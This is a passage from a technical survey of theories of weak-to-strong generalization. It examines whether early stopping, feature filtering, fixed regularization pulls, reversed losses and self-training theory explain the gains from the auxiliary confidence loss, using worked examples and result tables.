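The bracket is positive until t reaches about 6.9. The student answers every question correctly until then, and copies all of the supervisor's errors afterwards. Its fit to the weak labels improves throughout, so that fit can't be used to decide when to stop. If the student learns the error pattern at speed 1 and the true pattern at speed 0.1, the bracket is negative from the start and no stopping time helps.

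Suppose we add self-labels of +1 or −1, with a cut-off at zero, before t = 6.9. All of them are correct, so the mixed target on the supervisor's wrong answers is (1 − α)(−0.5y) + αy, which has the correct sign if α is above 1/3. The self-labels then preserve the correct answers from early training, so the student can train to the end without losing its gain, and nobody has to know when to stop.

Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain. With the target scaled to unit size, the student's squared error can't be smaller than the square of the supervisor's, up to a constant factor. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could therefore produce a student with an error of about 0.01 at best. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) continues this line of work.

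A limit of this kind can't hold for the confidence loss in general, because self-labels remove both the ceiling on the student's gain and the protection against doing worse than the supervisor. In the example, the supervisor's squared error is 0.5. As α approaches 1, the student's error approaches zero, because every self-label is correct. But if the student learns the error pattern first, its self-labels are wrong wherever the supervisor is, and its error approaches 0.8.

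### Errors that the student's features filter out

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain error correction through the features of the two models, without relying on early stopping. The student is a linear layer on fixed features, trained to minimize the squared difference from the weak labels plus a ridge penalty, which grows with the squared size of the layer's weights. Again, no term uses the student's own predictions as a target.

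Xue and colleagues divide each model's features into a principal part, whose patterns hold up from a finite sample to new data, and a remainder. A student can use the remainder to fit individual training examples, but what it learns that way has almost no effect on new ones. Their main theorem gives the average squared difference between the student and the ceiling model on new examples:

gap ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

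Here y lists the correct values for the n training inputs. P_w keeps the part of y that the supervisor's principal features can express, so (I − P_w)y is the part the supervisor fails to learn. Applying P_s to (I − P_w)y keeps what the student's principal features can express, and the student repeats only this part of the supervisor's error on new examples.

In the worked example, the true label y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's one useful feature is a mixture of y and noise, and its best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49 × noise, with a squared error of 0.4. The student has a feature equal to y and a very large number of random features. It uses the random features to fit the weak labels almost perfectly on the training examples, but they contribute almost nothing on new examples, which statisticians call benign overfitting. The student therefore predicts 0.6y on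 new examples, with a squared error of 0.16.

If the task were only to say whether y is positive, the student's prediction of 0.6y would always have the right sign, while the supervisor's would have it about 78% of the time. The student's PGR would be 1 in accuracy but 0.6 in squared error. A confidence term could still make the student's predictions larger in magnitude, but there would be no wrong answers for it to correct.

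On the training examples, however, this student has copied the weak labels, including the errors. Its hardened predictions there are the weak labels rounded to "yes" or "no". They contain no independent information, so the confidence term can add very little in a theory where the student fits every label. The students in the 2023 language experiments made only two passes over their data and may never have fit every label.

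Xue and colleagues also use the theorem to derive a score that needs no correct labels. It measures the overlap between what the supervisor can't express and what the student can. The score correlated strongly with the student's error in experiments that varied the supervisor across 150 small chemistry models, 22 text-embedding models, and 28 language models that supervised Qwen-7B. In the Qwen-7B experiments, they fine-tuned the whole student, which the theorem doesn't cover. The score may help someone choose a supervisor. But for a given pair of models and strength of regularization, it is the same with or without the confidence term, so it can't explain why adding that term would raise the PGR.

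Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the most recent account of which errors a student inherits. They consider any linear learner, meaning a training procedure whose predictions are a fixed linear function T of the labels. Ridge regression on fixed features qualifies, and so does gradient descent from zero with a fixed stopping time. If the supervisor's error is e = w − y, the student's error is

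p − y = Te − (y − Ty)

The first term is the part of the supervisor's error that the student learns in training. The second is the error the student would have even if it were trained on correct labels. In one of the paper's examples, the weak supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisor's largest errors fall outside what the student can represent.

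When training picks the closest function the student can represent, the two terms contribute separately to the squared error. With ridge regularization or early stopping, they can partly cancel, because an error in the weak labels may offset the student's tendency to predict values that are too small. Li and Cai warn that leaving out this interaction can turn a predicted gain into a loss.

The confidence loss isn't a linear learner, since a tiny change in a weak label can flip a self-label from 0 to 1. If we hold the self-labels fixed, the formula still applies, with the error of the mixed target in place of e:

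(1 − α)(w − y) + α(h − y)

The student filters out some of its supervisor's errors because it can't express them. But it can express its own errors, apart from the effect of rounding, because it produced them. Training on self-labels is therefore unlikely to filter those errors out.

Li and Cai also show that weak labels alone aren't enough to tell whether a student will improve on its supervisor. They construct two possible truths that are compatible with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's under one and 3 lower under the other. Self-labels computed from the same information can't distinguish the two cases. A pretrained student would add new evidence if its first answers favoured one case, but the main analysis assumes that training starts from zero.

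### Learning hard cases from easy ones

*From Linear to Nonlinear* allows the student's features to change during training. Each example contains a patch of noise and two signals related to the answer. Easy signals point directly to the answer. Hard signals can appear with a positive or negative sign for the same answer, so a linear supervisor can't use them, and its labels are no better than chance on examples where both signals are hard. Other examples contain one signal of each type. The supervisor labels those correctly using the easy signal, and a student with a nonlinear layer can learn the hard signal from them.

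The student minimizes logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with labels of exactly 0 or 1. These labels are the supervisor's answers without its confidence, and the loss has no term that uses the student's own predictions as targets. If data is plentiful, the theorem guarantees a stopping time at which the student answers every training example correctly, including those with wrong labels. At that point, it is also almost perfect on new examples.

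In a simulation with a supervisor of 85.1% accuracy and 20,000 examples, the student became nearly perfect early in training and then got worse. It memorized its labels with both 2,000 and 75 examples, but outperformed the supervisor only with 2,000. In a test on altered images of handwritten digits, the student's average advantage was about two points with 1,000 or 1,500 training examples and less than one point with 2,500. The student's accuracy varied by one to three points between runs, so this pattern is only weak support.

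The paper explains the late decline informally. Once the student has learned the signals, correctly labelled examples barely change it, but wrongly labelled ones still change it a lot. Among examples that have only hard signals and whose correct answer is "yes", about half the labels are wrong. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, a correct label pushes its logit up with strength 0.1, and a wrong one pushes it down with strength 0.9. On average, these examples pull the student's probability back towards 0.5.

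Adding the confidence term, with α = 0.75 and correct self-labels, raises the target on a wrongly labelled example from 0 to 0.75, so the downward push falls from 0.9 to 0.15. The upward push from a correctly labelled example is still 0.1, which nearly balances it. The group by itself would now settle at 0.875 instead of 0.5.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* leaves the auxiliary confidence loss to future work. Its setting looks promising, because the theorem already shows that at some point in training the student answers the wrongly labelled examples correctly. A proof would have to show that α rises late enough for the student to reach that point, but early enough to prevent the decline. With scarce data, the student may memorize the labels first, and the confidence term would then reinforce the errors.

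Several other theories use simpler students. Wu and Sahai's *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025) identifies when a student trained by a supervisor barely better than chance succeeds and when it can only guess. Ildiz and colleagues (2025) analyse linear regression on another model's outputs. They find that a weak model can sometimes be a better source of labels than a strong one, although this doesn't make error fall faster as data is added. Moniri and Hassani (2025) study how a student's regularization can help it outperform its supervisor.

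| Theory | Student's objective | What limits copying | Own predictions in the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Sahai | Fit every weak label with the smallest possible weights | Label errors that the student fits have little effect on new examples | No |
| Ildiz and colleagues | Squared error to the supervisor's outputs | Errors shrink in feature directions that the models don't share | No |
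| Moniri and Hassani | Squared error with a ridge penalty | The student's regularization | No |

### A fixed pull towards the original model

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analyse an objective that uses the strong model's own outputs. They treat the strong model before fine-tuning, which they call the source model, as a mixture of several behaviours, or concepts. It might answer questions in several different styles, for example. The weak supervisor shows which concept the developers want, but its answers contain errors. If s is an output of the source model, the student minimizes

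Σ (p − w)² + λ Σ (p − s)²

The parameter λ sets how much the source model's outputs count relative to the weak labels. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this method is generally not consistent, meaning that its predictions don't approach the truth even with unlimited data. The source model's outputs and the weak labels are both biased, and mixing them doesn't usually cancel the biases.

For a single question, the best prediction is (w + λs) / (1 + λ). If we set α = λ / (1 + λ), this becomes

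p = (1 − α)w + αs

This is the confidence loss's mixed target with s in place of h. λ = 1 corresponds to α = 0.5, and λ = 3 to α = 0.75. But s is an unrounded output from a fixed model, while h is a rounded prediction from a student that is still changing. The table compares the two for questions whose correct answer is "yes", with λ = 1 and α = 0.5. Each row can describe one question or a group of questions that the student treats alike. For a group, w is the average weak label. The self-label column assumes a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

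| Weak label w | Source model s | Result with the fixed pull | Result with self-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 if the student is still above 0.5 when α becomes large |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.825 if the student has risen above 0.5 by then |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 if the student has fallen below 0.5 by then |

In the first row, rounding matters because the source model is right but has low confidence, so its unrounded output is too weak to outweigh the label. In the second row, the source model is wrong and the labels are right on average. The fixed pull preserves the original mistake, but a student that has learned the correct answer from its labels can reinforce it. In the third row, the labels are consistently wrong. The fixed pull preserves the correct answer no matter how far training has moved the student, while the self-labels have already switched to the wrong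 answer.

The inconsistency proof does not cover the moving self-label, and even if it did, it wouldn't rule out a high PGR. The 2023 language experiments computed PGR from accuracy, and a prediction of 0.65 counts as correct when the true value is 1, even though it is a poor estimate of that value. The confidence loss would usually fail the proof's standard too, because a student that answers "yes" settles at (1 − α)w + α, which is 1 only if the weak label w is already 1.

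### Replacing the weak labels

The λ analysis builds on *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025). In that earlier model, a penalty of strength η keeps the student's parameters near those of the source model. The student's expected error is at least the supervisor's squared bias times (1/(1 + η))², plus the source model's squared bias times (η/(1 + η))². Increasing η reduces the supervisor's influence but adds more of the source model's bias. Somerstep and colleagues liken the confidence loss to increasing η.

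They could not test the actual loss because they had no access to the weights of the GPT models they used as students. Instead, they included each training question twice, once with the supervisor's answer and once with the strong model's own. This is close to the fixed pull with λ = 1. They used this method to train GPT-4o-mini to answer questions in the style of a pirate, with four weaker models as supervisors. GPT-4o then graded the content and style of the answers from 1 to 10. On 100 questions about common misconceptions, the average scores over the four supervisors were as follows:

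| Method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Doubled data, in place of the confidence loss | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Label refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The doubled data preserved most of the accuracy but lost much of the style, as we would expect from a fixed pull towards a model that doesn't write like a pirate. The loss that Burns and colleagues used might behave differently, because after a warm-up on the supervisor's answers, the student would already have begun to write like a pirate, and its self-labels would reinforce that style. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about their loss.

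In label refinement, which Somerstep and colleagues propose, the strong model writes new labels before any fine-tuning. Its prompt contains several questions with weak answers, followed by a new question. The strong model infers from the examples what kind of answer to give, and its response replaces the weak label. In one case, a supervisor was asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun* and answered John Wayne, in pirate style. GPT-3.5, prompted with other weakly labelled examples, kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman.

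The accompanying theorem assumes that the source model already contains the desired concept and that the examples in its prompt are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability that the model infers the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples. The later analysis in *Limitations of refinement methods* uses a more general theoretical model and finds that even unlimited refined data is slightly wrong, because the strong model still gives some weight to other concepts when its prompt is limited.

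Label refinement resembles the confidence loss with α = 1 and a frozen, prompted copy of the strong model as the source of the self-labels. Because the weak labels influence training only through the prompt, refinement partly tests whether the strong model's existing knowledge is enough. In experiments on mathematics problems, plain imitation often made GPT-3.5 less accurate, while training on refined labels made it more accurate. For GPT-4o-mini, the gains from refinement were small. Somerstep and colleagues argue that a real weak-to-strong gain should exceed the strong model's performance without weak supervision, which is not part of the PGR calculation.

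*Limitations of refinement methods* also describes a procedure that is consistent under strong assumptions about how clearly the concepts differ. The procedure separates the strong model's outputs by concept and uses the weak labels only to decide which concept to keep. In a small version of the pirate experiment, the researchers clustered the strong model's answers, found the cluster closest to the weak answers, and trained on that cluster. The student learned the style without losing accuracy. This works if the correct behaviour is already among the clusters, but the correct answers to a set of science questions may not form a separate cluster.

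### Could regularization do the same job?

In some settings, a ridge penalty or early stopping can work as well as self-labels. A ridge penalty of strength β shrinks a pattern that the student learns at speed k to a fraction k / (k + β) of its size without the penalty. In the earlier example, where the student learns the true pattern faster than the error pattern, any β above 0.125 makes the student answer every question correctly, even if it trains to the end. Early stopping and self-labels also produce perfect accuracy there.

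These methods differ when the student learns the error pattern first but starts with some knowledge of the task. Suppose we swap the two learning speeds and let the student begin with a score of 0.6y on every question. A ridge penalty that pulls the weights towards zero doesn't help at any strength, because it also removes the student's initial knowledge. Early stopping helps only if training ends before t reaches about 0.9, after which the student repeats the supervisor's errors. Self-labels with α = 0.5 preserve the correct answers if they take effect before then. A fixed pull towards the original scores also preserves them if λ is above about 0.83.

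In the 2023 trials, weight decay, dropout and LoRA did not help, and stopping training early, even at the best possible time, helped much less than the confidence loss. These results make it unlikely that any general method of limiting how closely the students fit the weak labels would have worked as well as the confidence loss. The results would make sense if the large students learned many of their supervisors' errors as quickly as they learned the task, because slowing both down would then not help.

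These preliminary trials don't refute the theorems, most of which concern a linear layer that starts from zero, whereas the main experiments fine-tuned whole pretrained models. The trials also didn't test the λ-weighted pull, because LoRA doesn't penalize changes in a model's answers. A fairer comparison would use correct answers to choose the best β, λ, stopping time and α for the same large student. If the confidence loss still did much better, neither restraint nor a fixed pull toward the original model's answers could account for its effect.

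## Do theories of confident students and reversed losses explain it?

The confidence loss lets students disagree with their supervisors, but it also pushes them towards confident predictions, and a recent theory links confidence itself to the gain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves an inequality in which low entropy in the student's predictions favours a better student. The paper cites the auxiliary confidence loss as a method that fits this result. Related work swaps the student's prediction and the weak label in the training loss, which reduces the effect of a wrong label on a confident student. Neither idea requires the student to train on its own answers.

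### An average over possible supervisors

The misfit theorems apply to one fixed supervisor and one fixed student. Xu and colleagues treat both as partly random, because a different sample of training data would have produced a different supervisor and therefore a different student. They average errors over possible supervisors and students as well as over inputs.

Several different supervisors could have led to the same trained student. Xu and colleagues average the predictions of these supervisors, giving more weight to the ones that are more likely given the student, and call the result the "posterior mean" teacher. Write m for this average. With squared error, the three-part split from the misfit proof becomes

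student error = supervisor error − misfit + 2E[(m − p)(y − p)]

Charikar and colleagues needed a convex set of functions that contains the truth in order to show that the last term can't be positive. Xu and colleagues drop both assumptions and instead limit how large the term can be:

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + ε

ε = 2 · √E[(p − y)²] · √E[(p − m)²]

The residual ε is zero if the student's predictions equal m. If ε is larger than the misfit, the inequality does not guarantee any gain. The paper proves versions of this result for all Bregman divergences, with the arguments in either order.

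To see what a student gains by matching m, suppose the correct value for a question is 1 and three equally likely supervisors would give it 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the student settles at 0.6 whichever supervisor trains it, then m is 0.6 and ε is zero. The supervisors' average squared error is 0.22, the average misfit is 0.06, and the student's squared error is 0.16. The student removes the 0.06 of error that comes from differences between the supervisors, but keeps the 0.16 that comes from their average being 0.4 below the correct value.

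This holds in general. A student that matches m makes the same average prediction as its supervisors, so it has the same bias (the error of the average prediction). It can improve on them only by reducing variance, the spread between training runs. But the errors a student can learn to copy are systematic, and systematic errors are part of the bias.

Xu and colleagues measured bias and variance in students from the GPT-2 and Qwen series. Bias made up much more of the loss than variance did, and larger students improved mainly because their bias was lower. Matching m can't explain that improvement, since it would leave every student with its supervisor's bias. The paper acknowledges that a fuller account will probably have to include how pretraining shapes a model's representations.

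The researchers also tested the averaging idea directly. They fine-tuned several copies of one small model on separate subsets of the data and trained students on the copies' combined predictions. These students had lower test loss than students with a single supervisor, mostly because of lower variance. The result supports using several supervisors, but it doesn't show that a student with only one supervisor will find the average by itself.

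In the paper's example, the student is a ridge regression on random features, trained on fewer examples than the inputs have dimensions. As the student grows wider, ε goes to zero and the misfit approaches B(1 − γ), where B is the variance of the supervisor's weights and γ is the number of examples per dimension. With B = 1 and 60 examples for every 100 dimensions, the student's error is 0.4 lower than the supervisor's.

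The student gains here because its examples don't reveal all of the supervisor's weights, and it leaves the unseen part near zero. But the theorem also assumes that the average supervisor's weights are negligible next to their random variation. Under that assumption, a model that always predicted zero would gain the full B and so beat the student. The example shows that ignoring part of a very noisy supervisor can help, but it doesn't cover a student that knows the task.

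Because the proof does not use the training objective, the inequality also holds for a student trained with the confidence loss. In the example with three supervisors, adding self-labels with α = 0.5 moves the student from 0.6 up to 0.8, because it answers "yes" at 0.6. If the correct value is 1, the student's error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, but the gain that the inequality guarantees shrinks from 0.06 to 0.02, because ε rises from zero to 0.08. If the correct value is 0, the student's error is 0.64, above the supervisors' 0.42.

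The theory gives no reason to expect the first case rather than the second. With squared error, the student's squared distance from m equals the misfit minus the spread of the supervisors around m. Self-labels increase the misfit but not the spread, so they move the student away from m, the only point where a gain is certain.

### From cross-entropy to low entropy

The link with confidence comes from applying the inequality to the KL divergence. The misfit is then KL(p‖w), which equals CE(p, w) − H(p). Substituting this gives, on average over inputs and training runs,

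CE(y, p) ≤ CE(y, w) − CE(p, w) + H(p) + ε

The student's entropy H(p) has a plus sign, so lowering it lowers the limit on the student's error. Xu and colleagues conclude that confident predictions help a student outperform its supervisor. They then write out the loss that Burns and colleagues used and observe that it "explicitly encourages entropy minimization". They offer no further theory of the confidence loss, and don't put the hardened prediction h into a theorem or analyse how it changes as the student learns.

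Lower entropy improves the limit only if the other terms stay the same, but CE(p, w) and ε also depend on p. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", there is only one possible supervisor, and its label is 0.3. A student that copies the label has an entropy of 0.61 and a cross-entropy of 1.20, the same as its supervisor. If the student moves to 0.1, its entropy falls to 0.33 and its misfit rises from zero to 0.12. On their own, both changes would improve the limit, but the student's cross-entropy rises to 2.30. The inequality still holds because ε rises from zero to 1.43.

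Entropy is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, so a student can lower it by exaggerating its supervisor's mistakes.

It also matters which questions a student is sure about. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies data in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right answer. In the Waterbirds images, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and a minority against land. Even when half of the students' weakly labelled training examples came from the minority group, the predictions with the lowest entropy came almost entirely from the majority group, and supervisor and student both nearly always labelled those examples correctly.

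High confidence was therefore a good sign that an answer was right, and the paper proposes a second round of student training that builds on this. But the supervisor was already right on these questions. A student could have low average entropy because it is very sure of its answers to the easy questions, while still repeating its supervisor's errors on the rest.

### Reversing the loss

Plain imitation minimizes CE(w, p). Reverse cross-entropy exchanges the weak label and the student's prediction:

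CE(p, w) = −p log w − (1 − p) log(1 − w)

Subtracting the student's entropy from this gives the reverse KL divergence, KL(p‖w). When we judge the student by ordinary cross-entropy, these reversed quantities measure the disagreement between student and supervisor in the 2026 inequality. Xu and colleagues therefore consider reverse cross-entropy the more natural training loss and conjecture that it helps reduce ε.

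Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue for reversing the loss because forward and reverse KL divergence treat uncertain labels differently. Forward KL penalizes a student heavily for giving a low probability to any answer that the label supports, so the student has to cover all of them, including the wrong ones. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the answer that the supervisor favours most, which statisticians call mode-seeking.

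The two divergences don't differ in this way on a single yes/no question, because both reach zero when p = w. The direction matters when the student can't match every label separately. For example, if the student treats three questions alike and their weak labels are 0.97, 0.25 and 0.25, forward KL leads it to the average label, 0.49, so it answers "no". Reverse KL leads it to the average of the labels' logits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.60, so it answers "yes". The confident label outweighs the two less confident ones, which helps if supervisors are more accurate when they are confident, but also gives confident mistakes more influence.

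Yao and colleagues also bound the student's error for both directions of KL, and find that the guarantees for reverse KL are at least comparable to those for forward KL. Their strongest result is that when a student fine-tunes only its last linear layer, reverse KL makes it better than its supervisor by at least the misfit. Like Mulgund and Pabbaraju's similar theorem, this result requires a convex set of functions that contains the truth. The objective in these theorems compares the student only with the weak labels, so it has no counterpart to h.

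Reverse cross-entropy pushes the student to more extreme predictions than reverse KL does. Without the entropy term, the loss is linear in the student's probability p, so its minimum on a single question is at 0 or 1. Weak labels of 0.3 and 0.49 both push the student to 0. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage when the supervisor has low confidence, and they prove a version of it for yes/no tasks. Their proof starts with labels close to 0 or 1 and moves them all towards 0.5 by the same factor.

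They tested this by moving the weak labels closer to 0.5. At the most extreme setting, a label of 0.99 became about 0.5005. Students trained by plain imitation quickly lost accuracy as the labels approached 0.5, whereas those trained with reverse cross-entropy remained accurate. Reverse cross-entropy recovers the supervisor's answer from a label that barely favours it, so the student becomes confident in that answer, whereas the confidence loss was meant to let a student confidently disagree with its supervisor.

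### Five objectives on one question

We can compare these objectives on the earlier question, where the correct answer is "yes", the weak label is 0.3 and the student starts at 0.8. Neither paper makes this comparison. As in the earlier calculations, we treat the question in isolation, hold α constant, fix the cut-off at 0.5 and take slopes with respect to the logit.

| Objective | Slope at p = 0.8 | Where p ends | Entropy there |
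|---|---|---|---|
| Forward cross-entropy (plain imitation) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Reverse KL | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 0.14 | Heads to 0 | Heads to 0 |
| Entropy penalty, α = 0.5 | 0.14 | About 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The last three objectives at first pull the student only weakly toward the supervisor's answer, and with nearly equal strength, so after a few updates the students would look much the same. As training continues, only the confidence loss preserves the student's disagreement with its supervisor. Reverse cross-entropy and the entropy penalty move the student's probability past 0.5 and make it more certain of the wrong answer than the supervisor is.

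The student that keeps the right answer also ends with the highest entropy of the five. At this value of α, the confidence loss leaves it less sure than it was at the start, and slightly less sure than plain imitation would. With α = 0.75 it would end at 0.825, with an entropy of 0.46. Low entropy can therefore accompany the effect of the confidence loss, but the loss protects a correct answer through h, which stays on the student's side of the cut-off while the prediction moves.

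An entropy penalty can also preserve this disagreement at α = 0.75, so the two differ partly in degree, although entropy penalties did less well in the 2023 trials.

### What shared parameters change

A defender of the reversed losses could reply that real questions are not isolated, because they share the student's parameters. The slopes of both reversed losses include the factor p(1 − p), which is small when the student is confident. If the student starts at 0.99 instead of 0.8, the pull of a 0.3 label rises from 0.50 to 0.69 under plain imitation. It falls from 0.36 to 0.05 under reverse KL, and from 0.14 to less than 0.01 under reverse cross-entropy. Labels that contradict a confident student therefore have little influence under the reversed losses, and other questions can determine which way the shared parameters move.

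Suppose the correct answer to two questions is "yes", and every update changes both logits by the same amount. On the first question, the student starts with a probability of 0.99 for "yes", and the weak label is 0.3. On the second, the student starts at 0.6, and the weak label is 0.8.

| Objective | First question ends at | Second question ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.93 | 0.17 |
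| Reverse KL | Above 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | Heads to 1 | Heads to 1 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

Under plain imitation, the wrong label on the first question influences the student so much that it also gets the second question wrong, even though the supervisor had it right. With the reversed losses, the correct label has more influence, so the student gets the second question right and still disagrees with its supervisor about the first. A reversed loss can therefore produce part of the confidence loss's effect without any self-labels. In this example, the effect is stronger than with self-labels at α = 0.5.

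The protection works only if training on other questions with good labels pushes the student in the right direction, and if the student starts out confident enough to keep the bad label's effect small in the meantime. It also preserves confident mistakes. If the correct answers to both questions were "no", the reversed losses would keep the student wrong on the first, even though its weak label favours "no".

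In the experiments with shrunken labels, Xu and colleagues found that reverse cross-entropy moved the student's parameters further than plain imitation did, which suggests that it doesn't simply keep the student near its starting point. When they tracked individual updates for one pair of GPT-2 models, the gradients were smaller but pointed in more consistent directions. That would fit a loss that gives little weight to conflicting labels, although the measurements don't show which examples produced the consistency.

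### Tests against the confidence loss

Xu and colleagues also trained students with the confidence loss itself. They used GPT-2 and Qwen models for language tasks and an AlexNet supervisor for images. The table shows the students' test accuracy on each dataset, averaged over the pairs of models. The task in CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF is to judge which of two chatbot replies is preferable, and in Amazon Polarity it is to judge whether a product review is positive. The last column shows results for the researchers' own method, which uses reverse cross-entropy for the supervisor's least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the others.

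| Dataset | Pairs | Plain imitation | Reverse cross-entropy | Confidence loss | Switching method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | 6 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 6 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 68.4% |
| Amazon Polarity | 3 | 95.9% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 64.2% | 49.7% | 64.9% | 65.9% |

The confidence loss beat plain imitation for 11 of the 17 pairs, and its accuracy was about 0.35 percentage points higher on average across all 17. This comparison somewhat favors the confidence loss, because the paper's table gives its best result from six settings. The paper also reports the best of several settings for the switching method, which beat the confidence loss for 16 pairs. These accuracies are reported without those of the supervisors and ceiling models, so we can't convert them to PGR.

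On the two preference datasets, reverse cross-entropy and the confidence loss beat plain imitation for the same pairs, all six on HH-RLHF and one on CAI-Harmless. The two losses may help for a similar reason, or the plain-imitation runs, which are the baseline for both comparisons, may have happened to go badly for those pairs. The two losses differ much more on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Reverse cross-entropy did 12 and 17 points worse than plain imitation for the two students, while the confidence loss did about as well for one and 1.4 points better for the other.

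The paper writes β for the weight on the weak labels and says that β rises from zero during the warm-up. Taken literally, this means the student starts by training only on its own answers, even though its final layer starts with random weights. Burns and colleagues instead started with only the weak labels. The paper may simply have swapped the two weights in its description, but if the description is accurate, the experiment tested a considerably worse version of the loss.

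Yao and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Xu and colleagues' team, had earlier trained GPT-2-series students with the confidence loss at α = 0.2. They show the accuracies in a chart and describe the improvement as slight. A low α makes sense for students this small, because they learn less in pretraining and their own answers are less reliable. But a low α also removes most of the protection against wrong labels. At α = 0.2, a student can maintain an isolated disagreement with its supervisor only if the weak label is between 0.375 and 0.625. In the example with a weak label of 0.3, the student's probability would fall below 0.5, which switches its answer to the supervisor's, and settle at 0.24.

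## Do theories of self-training and label correction explain it?

The confidence loss, unlike the reversed losses, is partly a form of self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Theorists studied self-training before weak-to-strong experiments began, and some of their theorems explain how a model can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. Most rely on the student treating similar examples alike.

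### How correct labels can spread over errors

Suppose the supervisor labels 100 questions whose correct answer is "yes", and gets 10 of them wrong. Call two questions neighbours if they are close rewordings of each other, and suppose the 10 mislabelled questions have 30 correctly labelled neighbours in total. If the student gives neighbours the same answer, repeating the 10 errors means contradicting at least 30 correct labels. Answering "yes" to everything contradicts only the 10 wrong labels, so the student fits the labels better by correcting the errors.

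This works because the neighbourhood is four times as large as the set of errors. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, call this property expansion. A class expands by a factor c if every set V of its examples, up to some maximum size, has a neighbourhood N(V) with

P(N(V)) ≥ min(c · P(V), 1)

where P is the share of the class. If the neighbourhood in the example contained only 15 questions, c would be 1.5. Repeating the errors there would contradict 5 correct labels and correcting them would contradict 10 wrong ones, so the student would repeat them.

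Wei and colleagues require expansion of the whole population of possible examples, because the examples in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. They consider a student that learns from the hard labels of an earlier model. Write E for that model's error rate, D for the share of examples on which the student disagrees with it, and R for the share on which a small change to the input can change the student's answer. The student minimizes

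(c + 1)/(c − 1) · D + 2c/(c − 1) · R − E

They prove that the error of any student is at most this quantity. A student that answered everything correctly would have D = E and R = μ, where μ is the share of examples that lie very close to another class. The student that minimizes the objective must do at least as well on it, so

student error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · E + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

The student's error is at most 6% if c = 6, the earlier model is wrong on 15% of the examples in each class, and the classes are well separated (μ = 0). The bound is below E only if c is above 3. Wei and colleagues assume that it is, and that the earlier model is wrong on less than a third of each class.

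In weak-to-strong training, the earlier model would be the weak supervisor. The student would then be trained to imitate hard labels and satisfy a consistency requirement, and its own predictions would not be used as targets. Burns and colleagues saw no improvement when they penalized students for answering reworded questions differently. This is mild evidence that consistency is not what plain imitation lacks, though their large students may already have been consistent enough.

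Wei and colleagues also prove a result for training without labels. The student minimizes R, but it must assign enough examples to each class, since otherwise it could be perfectly consistent by always answering "yes". The batch cut-off in the confidence loss prevents the same collapse. Without labels, however, the student can separate the two classes but can't determine which one is "yes".

Self-labels would strengthen whichever answer prevails in a neighbourhood, as with the earlier groups of similar questions. That answer is the correct "yes" with 40 questions and the supervisor's mistaken "no" with 15.

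### Does the guarantee depend on how the student was trained?

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, apply expansion directly to weak labels. Within each class, they compare the examples the supervisor labelled correctly with those it labelled wrongly. Suppose the student correctly answers a share s of the first group. If expansion from the first group to the second has factor c, the neighbours of those examples make up at least c · s of the second group. A student that gives neighbours the same answer also gets these right. With c = 0.8 and s = 0.95, it corrects at least 76% of the supervisor's errors. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction.

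Their bound uses the same E, D and R, now measured within one class, with R the share of examples on which the student is inconsistent with its answers to neighbours. With k = c/(1 − E + cE),

student error ≤ [D − E(2k − 1) + 2kER] / (1 − 2kE)

The theorem holds for "an arbitrary classifier" that agrees often enough with the weak labels and with its own answers on neighbouring inputs. Lang and colleagues are mainly interested in students that minimize disagreement with the weak labels, but the proof doesn't require this. The bound therefore also covers a student trained with the confidence loss, if the student meets those conditions, but it doesn't explain why the loss would produce such a student.

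The bound also gets worse as the student disagrees more with its supervisor. When c = 0.848 and E = 0.11, a perfectly consistent student that disagrees with 12% of the weak labels has an error of at most 0.05. If it disagrees with 17%, the bound rises to 0.11, which is no better than the supervisor's error.

Very low disagreement is a problem too. At 5%, the formula gives a negative error unless R is at least 0.16, so a student that copies this closely must often answer neighbouring questions differently. The confidence loss might help by reducing R, because it pushes predictions away from the cut-off, where a small rewording is most likely to change the answer. But to improve the bound in this example, R would have to fall by more than five percentage points for each point of added disagreement. Lang and colleagues trained ordinary linear classifiers, so their experiments don't show whether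 this happens.

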